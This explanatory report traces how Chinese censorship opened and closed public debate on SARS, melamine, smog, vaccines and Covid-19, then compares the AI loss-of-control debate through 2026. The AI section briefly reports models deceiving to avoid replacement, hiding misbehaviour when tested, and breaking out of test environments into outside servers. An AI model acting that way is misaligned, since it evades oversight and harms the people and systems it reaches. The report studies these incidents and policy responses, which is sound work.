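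According to the Hangzhou files, officials gave each website 100 points at the start of the quarter and deducted some for poor policing of comments. In early 2020, two websites lost ten points each for illegal information about the epidemic, while a government portal gained two points for helping to guide opinion. One district had 1,500 "cybersoldiers" watching closed WeChat groups. Urun, a company that sold to local governments, made software that let managers assign and pay for comments. In Guangzhou, an original post of more than 400 characters earned $25, and flagging a negative comment for deletion earned 40 cents.

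The Hangzhou files include instructions to keep "incurable" and "fatal" out of headlines and "lockdown" out of stories about travel restrictions. Newspapers outside Hangzhou probably received similar orders, since some of the instructions came from the CAC's national campaign, but files from one city can't establish how the whole country worked. A hacker group supplied the files, and the reporters independently verified many of the documents.

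### Reporters after the window closed

Chinese magazines continued to test the limits of censorship after 3 February. Late that month *Caixin* reported that officials had told laboratories around the new year to stop testing samples of the new virus and destroy them. The Chinese-language article soon disappeared. On 10 March, the day Xi visited Wuhan, the magazine *Renwu* published an interview in which Ai Fen described her reprimand and regretted that she had not told more people. Censors deleted it within hours. Users then reposted it backwards, in emoji and in Morse code, which helped it get past keyword filters and also mocked the censorship.

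Reporters without an employer faced the greatest risk of prison. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer from Shanghai, travelled to Wuhan in early February 2020 and posted videos of hospitals, a crematorium and empty streets on WeChat, Twitter and YouTube. Police detained her in May. Prosecutors accused her of spreading false information and giving interviews to foreign media, and on 28 December a Shanghai court sentenced her to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". She went on hunger strike, and the prison force-fed her.

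Zhang left prison in May 2024 and began writing about detained activists, and police took her away again that August. In September 2025 a court gave her a second four-year sentence on the same charge, according to Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation. The second case was apparently about her later posts on human rights, much as Jiang Yanyong's detention in 2004 was about 1989, so it is weak evidence of how the authorities treat talk about Covid-19 today. Her first prison sentence is strong evidence, because nearly all of that case was based on her three months in Wuhan.

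Prominence at home did not protect critics either. Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property developer and Party member with connections to the leadership, wrote an essay attacking Xi's handling of the epidemic. Chai Jing, by contrast, had never blamed the top leader. Friends reported Ren missing on 12 March 2020. In September a Beijing court sentenced him to 18 years for corruption, a far heavier penalty than any known critic of the smog received. The official charge did not mention the essay, but WeChat had been blocking terms that linked his name with "cover up the facts".

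Police also detained two young men, Chen Mei and Cai Wei, in April 2020 over a website that archived deleted articles, and a court later sentenced each of them to 15 months in prison.

### Research into the origin of the virus

On the question of the virus's origin, scientists lost the freedom to publish more completely than journalists did. In January 2020 the authorities closed Zhang Yongzhen's Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" a day after his team published the first genome of the virus. In March the State Council centralised approval of Covid-19 research papers, and in April two universities posted notices on their websites that work on the virus's origin needed central approval. The notices were soon removed, but the Associated Press later obtained documents that confirmed the central controls.

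Officials at first pointed to the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. After the United States began to blame China, a Chinese diplomat, Zhao Lijian, suggested in March 2020 that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. State media then discussed an American military laboratory at length, while WeChat blocked several keyword combinations about a laboratory in Wuhan and others about Zhao himself. In 2021 China rejected the World Health Organization's plan for a second phase of research that included an audit of Wuhan's laboratories. In April 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the United States first.

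So people in China can openly discuss the origin of Covid-19 only if they look for it abroad. A scientist in Wuhan and a commentator in Beijing can mention the same question, but the scientist has evidence that could embarrass the state and needs permission to publish it. The limits on discussing Changsheng were different, because people could at least name a Chinese culprit.

### Doubt as an offence

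China contained its first outbreak by April 2020 and for more than two years tried to stop every later one with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine. The policy spared the country many of the deaths that other countries suffered in 2020 and 2021. Xi took personal credit for it, which made the policy harder to question as the virus changed.

In the summer of 2021 Zhang Wenhong, a well-known Shanghai doctor, wrote that the world would have to learn to live with the virus. Nationalists attacked him, and his university investigated his doctoral thesis for plagiarism before clearing him. Gao Qiang, who had announced the true SARS figures in April 2003 and later became health minister, wrote against "coexistence with the virus" on a *People's Daily* site. Police in Jiangxi province detained a schoolteacher for 15 days after he suggested coexistence in an online comment.

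Shanghai's long lockdown in the spring of 2022 produced much more criticism. "Voices of April", a six-minute video, played recordings of hungry residents, desperate parents and tired officials over views of the city. It did not call for protest or attack the Party. Users spent a night reposting it in dozens of altered versions, upside down or inside cartoons, while censors deleted one after another.

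On 5 May 2022 the Politburo Standing Committee promised to struggle against all words and deeds that "distort, doubt or deny" the country's epidemic policy. The statement created no new criminal offence, but local police could already bring charges of spreading rumours and provoking trouble, and platforms now knew to treat any argument that the policy cost too much as doubt or denial. Five days later Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, said that zero-Covid was unsustainable. Chinese platforms removed his remarks, including a post by the United Nations' Weibo account.

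Senior experts were not exempt from the limits on debate. In April 2022 Zhong Nanshan, whose statement had opened the debate in January 2020, co-wrote a journal article saying that China could not pursue zero-Covid indefinitely and needed an orderly way to reopen. A Chinese version circulated briefly and then disappeared.

People could complain fairly safely about how local officials enforced Covid policy, but those who criticised the policy itself risked having their posts deleted, or worse. In January 2022, a hospital in Xi'an turned away a heavily pregnant woman because of a test result, and she lost her baby outside its doors. State media covered the case, and the city punished hospital managers. Ministries also criticised local governments that added restrictions of their own.

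Shao's distinction doesn't easily explain this, because whether a lockdown prevents more deaths than it causes is a question about performance. The question became political because the top leader had tied his authority to one answer. The King team's findings don't fit either, since censors removed criticism that had no link to a protest. Gueorguiev and Malesky's account of invited criticism fits better, since officials had said plainly that they didn't want any.

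### The protests and the reversal

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped residents or delayed the fire engines. Local officials denied this. Over the next few days protesters gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities and on university campuses. Many held up blank sheets of paper to protest censorship. Some in Shanghai called on Xi and the Party to step down.

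Censors removed images of the crowds and of blank paper, as the collective-action theory predicts. Police searched phones for foreign apps and, over the following weeks, quietly detained participants, including an editor at a university press in Beijing. Several women in her circle spent about four months in custody.

The government gave way on policy while it punished the protesters. It had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, and infections were spreading faster than local governments could trace them or pay for tests. The protests therefore probably hastened the end of zero-Covid without being its only cause. On 30 November Sun Chunlan, the vice-premier in charge of the epidemic response, said the virus had become less dangerous. On 7 December the government ended most lockdowns, mass testing and compulsory quarantine in central facilities.

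Public messaging reversed within about two weeks. Zhong Nanshan now suggested calling the disease a "coronavirus cold". State media that had warned in October against "lying flat" now told readers that most cases were mild and that each person was the first guardian of their own health. The teacher in Jiangxi had been detained for 15 days for expressing a milder version of this view.

Platform moderation then began to protect the new policy. In early January 2023 Weibo announced that it had dealt with 12,854 violations, including attacks on experts, scholars and medical workers, and had suspended or banned 1,120 accounts. Some of those attacked were experts who had defended zero-Covid and then defended its end. Someone who supported zero-Covid throughout could have agreed with official policy in November and been penalized for expressing the same opinion in January.

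Case and death figures became the sensitive subject, as they had been in 2003. The National Health Commission stopped publishing daily case counts on 25 December 2022. In mid-January officials reported almost 60,000 Covid-related deaths in hospitals since 8 December, a total that left out people who died at home. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle later estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths in the two months after the reversal. They relied on obituaries from Chinese universities and on internet search data, so their figure is uncertain, but error seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between it and the official total. In July 2023 the government of Zhejiang province published figures showing that cremations in the first quarter had risen by about 70 percent from a year earlier, then removed them.

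### What people can discuss now

| Clock | Changsheng vaccines | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | "King of Vaccines": 21 to 22 July 2018 | Ai Fen's interview: published and removed on 10 March 2020 |
| Window | 22 July to 24 or 25 July 2018 | 20 January to 3 February 2020 |
| Topic | From 22 July 2018; a vaccine law followed in 2019 | From 20 January 2020; still running in 2025, with much of the mortality data missing |

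The vaccine law, in force since December 2019, raised penalties for manufacturers and, like the food safety law, reserved the release of important safety information for regulators. Parents can discuss vaccines and compare brands, but the law did not give journalists any right to publish a leaked inspection report before regulators did.

Covid-19 is an ordinary medical subject again. Doctors discuss new variants, the national disease-control centre publishes infection data, and people write about having caught the virus or lost a job during the lockdowns. They can praise the medical workers of Wuhan and criticise particular local officials for cruelty. They have much less freedom to ask how many people died in the winter of 2022, why the government had not vaccinated more old people before it reopened, or who decided to keep the zero-Covid policy for so long. In February 2023 the Politburo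 Standing Committee declared a "decisive victory" and called the outcome a miracle in human history, which left little room for an inquiry.

The protests remain closed to public debate. In January 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Pinlin to three and a half years in prison for making a documentary about the blank-paper demonstrations, more than two years after the government had ended the lockdowns that the demonstrators opposed.

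Li Wenliang's Weibo page stayed online after his death, and for years strangers left messages under his last post, telling him about the weather, their exams and the end of the lockdowns. Censors could delete political comments there, and they let the others stay.

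## AI loss of control, 2023 to December 2026

In the earlier cases, people got into trouble for reporting a danger before officials announced it. For years, AI loss of control was only a forecast, so there were no hidden patients or local failures to expose. Chinese scientists warned about it publicly, sometimes in state-run outlets, well before a top leader did. As with GM food, officials joined an existing discussion.

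### What scientists were saying before officials did

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists dated statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI is an American institute that warns about superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every respect). It compiled the list to show that China wants to cooperate, so the quotations are selective, but the dates are useful.

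Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed two international appeals in 2023, one of which called for a pause in giant AI experiments. In July he told the UN Security Council that AI might replace humans and cause their extinction, and the English edition of *Global Times* published his remarks. The same month China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. In March 2024 Zeng said in an interview that many people expected a superintelligence to compete with humans for resources.

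In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, started a series of dialogues on AI safety with two Western researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Zhang's institute reports on the meetings on its website. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants warned that groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

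Academics could also publish on the subject. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), of Fudan University in Shanghai, published *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* in a Chinese technical journal. They wrote that the risks might include human extinction, but that general AI would have to come first and still faced obstacles.

These scientists held senior posts and accused nobody in China. In the terms of Shao's study, they neither complained about the government's performance nor challenged Party rule, so censors had little reason to stop them.

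### From a technical framework to Xi's speech

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in an official document to September 2024. According to that document, an AI safety framework released under the CAC's guidance, nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and that might compete with humans for control.

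An expanded version of the framework followed in September 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gathers resources and seeks power. It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle guards against risks to human survival, and described a possible case of AI "breaking loose".

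The CAC is a central body, so September 2024 is the earliest date for an official acknowledgement inside China. But the framework was a technical document for developers and regulators, and probably few other people read it.

The subject reached the Party's main newspaper on 9 January 2026, when *People's Daily* printed an interview with Zeng on page 7, conducted by Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators. Zeng distinguished general AI, which he described as a useful tool at about the human level, from superintelligence, which might become conscious and act in ways that people could neither understand nor control. He cited research in which current models used deception to avoid replacement and hid bad behaviour when they noticed they were being tested. Developers now give models human values mainly by training them on human feedback, and Zeng thought this would probably fail with a superintelligence.

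Peng raised the objection that earlier technologies had also caused worry, and that societies had learned to keep the benefits and avoid the harm. Zeng answered that no earlier tool could have had a mind of its own. Peng then remarked that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor, and asked how to keep blind competition from ending in loss of control. Zeng called for an international body with real powers, and said it was "better to slow down a bit" than to rush humanity into disaster. China Daily published this translation on 12 February in *Superintelligence development* (2026), a set of excerpts with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own.

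An interview commits the Party much less than an editorial does. But *People's Daily* chose the guest and the questions, and *Global Times* reposted the text on its Chinese-language site. After that, an editor who wanted to print an argument for developing superintelligence more slowly could cite *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper.

Later in January Xi told a Politburo study session that China must not let new technology "spiral out of control". *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, presents this mainly as a warning about AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, reads it more cautiously in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project. She says Xi was discussing future technologies in general, which would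 mean he had not yet said publicly that AI in particular might escape control.

He did so on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control" (in the English version MIRI quotes) and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

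She also doubts that Xi necessarily means what Western researchers mean by the phrase. They worry mostly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In Chinese policy, "control" may also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay about preserving human judgement and power in the age of AI, a much broader concern than alignment. However, Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, so he may be worried about flaws in the models themselves as well as how people use them.

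Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, attributes the change to the progress of Chinese companies. While their models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and regulated applications instead. Now that the models are close to the best American ones, Lu argues, China has to address the worries of foreign governments and customers if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or merely opportunistic.

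### How central outlets repeated the speech

The first commentaries on the speech said little about machines escaping control. On 19 July a commentator for *Qiushi*'s website repeated Xi's line that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily. The commentator listed the risks as biased algorithms, people trapped in narrow information feeds, and misuse of data. On 20 July *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua publishes for the Central Propaganda Department, carried a Xinhua commentary under Xi's heading about risk awareness. The commentary's summary named ethics, data security and regulation.

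Discussion then turned to an incident in America. In mid-July two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Who Will Take the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?*, published on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened. The commentary compared the models to a candidate who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. It also explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because it has no other goal.

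Zhong Yan also quoted the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and the sceptic Yann LeCun's reply that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. The commentary, which appeared on the Party's own website, included the main argument that AI could escape control and concluded that more and more people regard this as a "real" risk.

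### The "intelligence explosion" article in *Qiushi*

According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), *Qiushi* warned on 16 November 2026 of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly and might then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, is looser than the English one, and some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of intelligence.

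*Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches as well as essays by officials and scholars, so an article isn't policy just because it appears there. In a summary, jacquesthibs attributes the warning to the journal and notes that some may read it as the journal's own view. The article doesn't call for slowing AI development.

The article's ideas had already appeared in official texts. The 2025 framework mentioned a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and its search for power, and the commentary on the CAC's website mentioned human survival. The article brought these ideas from a regulator's website to the Central Committee's theoretical journal, which officials in every field read.

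Not all other central outlets adopted the wording. On 1 December, two weeks after the earlier article, *People's Daily* printed Zhang Hongshi's *Accelerate the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System* (2026), which *Qiushi*'s website reposted. Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, quoted Xi's July speech at length and still used Xi's vocabulary. He named "system loss of control" as one risk among several, alongside deepfakes and misuse of data, and asked for human backup for high-risk systems, but did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. Another outlet may have repeated the stronger language, but Zhang's text shows that this was not required.

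| Claim | Published by scientists | Central document, leader or outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI could seek resources and compete with people | Zeng, March 2024 | Framework of September 2024 |
| AI could end human survival | Zeng, July 2023; Yao and Zhang, 2024 | Commentary on the CAC's website, after September 2025; *Qiushi*, November 2026 |
| Work on superintelligence should go slower | Zeng, who signed the pause letter of 2023 | *People's Daily*, January 2026, as a scholar's opinion |
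| The state must prevent loss of control over AI | Yao, Zhang Yaqin and others, from 2023 | Framework of September 2025; Xi, July 2026 |

So official statements added little to what scientists could say. They probably helped everyone else more, because a local newspaper or a provincial academy can now treat the subject as part of carrying out Xi's instructions, as Zhang's article does.

### The AI Frontiers study

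Popular media had also been discussing the subject before Xi's speech. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), published on 18 May, reports a study by a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. The researcher collected more than 60 mainland Chinese sources that discussed any of four American texts:

- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which argues for an American crash programme to keep the lead in AI.
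- "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which describes a race between the United States and China.
- "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which sets out the main risks of powerful AI.

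"Superintelligence Strategy", "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay all predict superintelligence within a few years, and all four appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China. The researcher found six Chinese articles on "Superintelligence Strategy", 13 on "Situational Awareness" and more than 20 on each of the others. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more than 100,000. Total readership was probably over a million each for "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay. Discussions of Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew nearly 280,000 views.

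Of the 61 main sources, 85 percent took no position on the text they described, but many summaries were urgent in tone. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car has already gone over a cliff. Technology accounts on WeChat and commercial financial media published most of the coverage. State-affiliated outlets published less. *The Paper*, a state-run news site in Shanghai, covered two of the texts, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

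The researcher also found that only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, mostly in passing, although it is central to all four texts. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat that could create an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated almost all of that essay but left out the paragraph on the Party. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". One popular account's timeline of "AI 2027" omitted everything about China.

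The researcher thinks the omissions were probably self-censorship, since the originals are accessible and some sources did mention China. Editors may also have expected readers to care more about the technology than about geopolitics. That would explain a short summary, but not why a near-complete translation dropped one paragraph.

The study collected articles that were online in 2026, so it could not include any that censors had already removed. The sample would look just as calm if censors had deleted every article that criticised Chinese AI policy. The study also covers only reactions to foreign writers. It is strong evidence that a Chinese reader could learn why some Americans fear superintelligence, but much weaker evidence on whether a Chinese writer could say that Chinese companies or ministries are making the danger worse.

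### Whom people can blame

So far the examples of dangerous AI in state and Party media are mostly American. Zhong Yan's commentary blamed the Hugging Face break-in partly on the United States, saying it lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. The commentary also criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

In September Chinese media carried two American warnings about AI with little apparent restraint. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm* (2026), published by the Shanghai news site Guancha, summarised an essay on "alien minds" by Jakub Pachocki. Guancha told readers that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems, and that people might well be losing their understanding and control of AI. The same day Guangming Online, the site of a central newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report that three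 Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translates the opening of that report in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

In August a Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. This was at least a mild version of what Zhong Yan described, though the OpenAI models went on to attack another company. Because *Qiushi*'s website explained the American case so quickly, that case is a useful comparison for how Chinese media handle a domestic one.

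Chinese experts do discuss the general problem at home. In a November 2026 Global Times article, *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, Dong Yinpeng of the safety company Fangcun AI warned that some models, which he did not name, could already carry out attacks on their own and might come to threaten critical infrastructure. He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said AI must never become an opaque "black box".

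This resembles the treatment of the origin of Covid-19, which people can discuss freely if they suggest the virus came from abroad. The comparison is limited because no Chinese AI system has caused a disaster that officials need to explain.

### The argument over slowing down

The call for slower development is the most disputed part of the debate. In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to a Straits Times headline, *Global Times* called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic. *Global Times* had just reported the researchers' fear of extinction without attacking it. It objected to the proposed remedy, which would have asked Chinese companies to slow down as well.

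Global Times returned to the theme around the end of November, when a New York Times opinion piece predicted that China would panic about AI and restrain its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* replied that public discourse in China was "more clear-eyed" than in the United States, where people were debating whether to slow AI "arbitrarily". The article praised China's safety measures, so it didn't deny the risks. But a Chinese writer who sounded frightened would now be contradicting a state newspaper's description of the national mood.

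The Party press had already treated some fear of AI as a mistake. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a journal *Qiushi* publishes, printed three essays on what people need as AI grows stronger. In the first, Yang Jianlei wrote that people panicked about "machines replacing humans" because they did not understand the technology, and that such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgement. He described AI as a tool with no consciousness or values of its own, whereas Zeng had told *People's Daily* five months earlier that superintelligence might have both. Zeng still spoke publicly about the risks after Yang's essay appeared. On 4 July, two days into a forum in Beijing, he said that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed. Guancha used the remark as the headline of its report.

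In early December two senior advisers spoke against slowing AI development. Their remarks appeared on 72news.ru, a Russian site citing the news agency TASS, which had taken them from the South China Morning Post, so the wording has passed through several translations. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said development was the main thing and fears alone should not lead to restrictions. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, said evidence and the market should decide the pace. He advised ignoring influential people with interests of their own, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

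Their position partly overlaps with Zeng's. Gao would restrict systems that can change their own goals or exceed their designers' limits, and Zeng fears roughly the same behavior from superintelligence. Zeng welcomed general AI and asked for a slightly slower pace on superintelligence. The two sides disagree about whether anyone should slow down before such a system exists.

These remarks show which side has stronger official support, but they don't prove that the other side is forbidden. Gao and Gong are advisers and can't order a deletion. Xi wants AI to run both fast and steadily, so each side can quote part of his statement. It is more telling that Zhong Yan, Yang and Zhang Hongshi all supported faster or continued development while discussing the risks. Zeng's interview is the clear exception in a central outlet, and even he said developed countries with advanced technology had the greater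 responsibility for preventing reckless development.

### AI as a threat to the Party

A minister can publicly link AI to the survival of Party rule. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in a government outlet. The Straits Times reports that he warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, instead emphasises a warning that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power and to political stability. The two reports probably describe the same essay.

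Chen's argument turns the subject into a matter of state security. A scientist can discuss a machine that escapes its makers as an engineering problem, but discussing what people might do to the Party with AI comes close to a subject the security ministry handles. Wall Street News seems to have noticed the difference months earlier, when it kept Amodei's general discussion of authoritarian misuse and cut the paragraph about the Party.

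The Chinese phrase for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan*, also means AI security, so official usage blurs the two. China Media Project examined standards that the CAC released under that heading in March 2025, which list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. One of the drafting bodies helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

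These rules govern what chatbots say and don't restrict discussion of loss of control. But "AI safety" may mean censorship of chatbots when a Chinese official praises it, and something else, such as preventing loss of control, when a Chinese critic asks for more of it. Readers of the official statements have to look for the word *shikong* (loss of control) to tell which is meant.

### Deletions, directives and punishments

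None of the studies and reports on AI described above mentions a directive against discussing loss of control, a deleted article on the subject or a person punished for commenting on it. But none was designed to find such cases, so some may exist.

Some indirect evidence suggests that censors did not treat the subject as forbidden. The four American texts were accessible in May 2026, with their gloomiest predictions intact. Zeng spoke about extinction in Beijing in July and kept his platform. The CAC did not list worry about AI among the targets of its campaign against AI misuse. But this evidence concerns experts, large media companies and popular accounts. It shows little about how censors would treat an employee of a Chinese AI company who reported that a model had escaped a test, the closest equivalent to Jiang Yanyong or Li Wenliang.

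Such an employee would face several of the limits from earlier cases at once. The report would accuse a Chinese company, possibly before regulators had announced anything, and might reveal technical information that the state considers sensitive. If it led people to organise, it would conflict with Xi's instruction to stop inflammatory online behaviour from moving offline, which he gave in a November 2025 speech on the online environment, according to a summary by the Hong Kong news site HK01. No known Chinese protest has concerned the risk of losing control of AI, so the authorities' response to one remains untested.

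### The clocks for AI

| Clock | Started | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Item: Zeng's interview in *People's Daily* | 9 January 2026 | Still online after almost 11 months |
| Window | September 2024, or 17 July 2026 if only a top leader's words about AI count | No central restriction identified |
| Topic | September 2024 | Still running after 27 months |

The early start date follows the rule used for smog, which counts from when a central body set a standard. The later date may describe the window better, because the framework addressed specialists, and Xi's speech was the first to give every newspaper words to repeat. AI Frontiers found more coverage of the texts from 2025 and 2026 than of those from 2024, but the researcher attributes this partly to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Discussion may have widened because people could see AI improving,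 and official statements then gave further permission.

The official statements have already led to rules that could outlast the window. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, require developers to be able to detect and block improper behaviour, and leave final decisions to users. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. As with food safety and vaccines, that law will matter to journalists mainly for its provision on who may announce an accident.

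## What the earlier cases predict for the AI discussion

Nobody has yet found a central order restricting discussion of AI loss of control. Such a restriction followed in every earlier debate except the one about GM food, after a delay of two days to three years.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who opened it | Whom people could blame | Item | Window | Topic | Punishments | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
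| SARS | Central Committee and health ministry, 20 April 2003 | Two dismissed officials; local governments | *Caijing* issue: off newsstands the same day | About 2 months | Open 10 years later | Two editors dismissed; police inquiries into "rumours" | Emergency regulations; direct disease reporting |
| Melamine and food safety | A Shanghai newspaper, 11 September 2008; the health ministry followed | Sanlu, its suppliers, city officials, one agency head | Some posts: gone within 18 days | 2 days at most | Open almost 17 years later | Zhao Lianhai, who organised parents: two and a half years in prison | Food Safety Law |
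| GM food | Xi's remarks, published 25 September 2014 | American seed companies; Chinese scientists | Cui's film: no known removal | No known end | Open 7 years later | None known | Fines for unlabelled GM food |
| Smog | State Council, 29 February 2012 | Polluters; weak enforcement | *Under the Dome*: 6 or 7 days | About 3 years | Open 14 years later | Chai's career in China over; protesters briefly held | Hourly PM2.5 readings |
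| Changsheng vaccines | Li Keqiang, 22 July 2018 | The company | "King of Vaccines": 1 day | 2 or 3 days | Still open | None known over comment on this case | Vaccine law |
| Covid-19 | Xi's instruction, 20 January 2020 | Wuhan officials; harsh local enforcement | Ai Fen's interview: hours | 14 days | Open 5 years later, with gaps | Zhang Zhan: four years in prison | Infection data, but little on deaths |
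| AI loss of control | CAC framework, September 2024; Xi, 17 July 2026 | Mostly American companies | Zeng's interview: online after 11 months | No known end | Open after 27 months | None known | Guidelines on AI agents |

No topic in the table has closed, but the windows vary greatly in length. The two shortest each opened when a company turned out to have given children a bad product, and the next shortest were those for the two epidemics. Smog, which had built up over many years and had thousands of culprits, had the longest window that closed. The window for GM food, which had hurt nobody whom critics could name, has no known end.

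That ordering could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the authorities restrict discussion fastest when a particular event has led to injuries, an identifiable culprit and awkward questions about who knew. Loss of control has led to none of these in China, so for now it resembles smog and GM food more than melamine or Covid-19. By early December, the AI window had lasted longer than four of the five windows that closed, even if counted only from Xi's speech in July 2026. If counted from September 2024, it was still about nine months shorter than the smog window.

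### How long the discussion will last

Officials and specialists will very probably still be allowed to discuss loss of control several years from now, because the idea appears in too many official documents to disappear quietly. In September 2026 the government published a third version of its AI safety framework, with an English text. The framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control, according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, singled out models that break out of test environments and attack outside systems.

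Writing, explaining and applying such documents gives engineers and law professors a reason to publish on the subject. Laws and technical standards kept debate on food safety and smog open in the same way. The Propaganda Department would also find it awkward to ban a phrase that Xi has used in public. Thorbecke notes that Xi also told President Trump that AI must stay under human control.

This prediction is modest because a topic can stay open while people say very little about it. Zhang Hongshi's December article in *People's Daily*, which includes loss of control in a list of risks, suggests as much.

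Single popular works are much less safe from censorship. Censors removed Ai Fen's interview, "King of Vaccines" and *Under the Dome* within a week, though discussion of each topic continued. They did not remove Cui's GM film or *Dying to Survive*. The removed works all made the Chinese government look slow or dishonest about an ongoing harm, while *Dying to Survive* presented its problem as solved and Cui's film attacked a policy that officials had not settled. A Chinese film about AI would therefore risk removal if it argued that Chinese ministries were failing to control Chinese companies, and the risk would be higher if it appeared just before a political meeting.

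The survival of the American texts on superintelligence is weak evidence against this, because far fewer people read them than saw at least part of *Under the Dome*. No Chinese work on AI risk is known to have reached an audience as large as the film's, so nobody has seen how censors would react to one that did.

Censors have restricted a popular AI event before, though it had nothing to do with loss of control. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a leaked notice, published by China Digital Times, that forbade every website to livestream the match. The government was about to promote AI as a national priority, so it can hardly have objected to the technology. It may have feared a humiliating defeat on live video, or it may not have wanted to advertise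 Google, whose services it blocks. The ban covered one broadcast and did not restrict AI as a subject.

The window for public debate about AI may well close without outsiders noticing. A leaked order banning the subject would be easy to recognise, but an instruction not to "hype" it, or a change in what platforms recommend, would leave existing articles online and lead to fewer new ones. After a few months, it would be hard to tell whether officials had restricted the debate or the public had lost interest.

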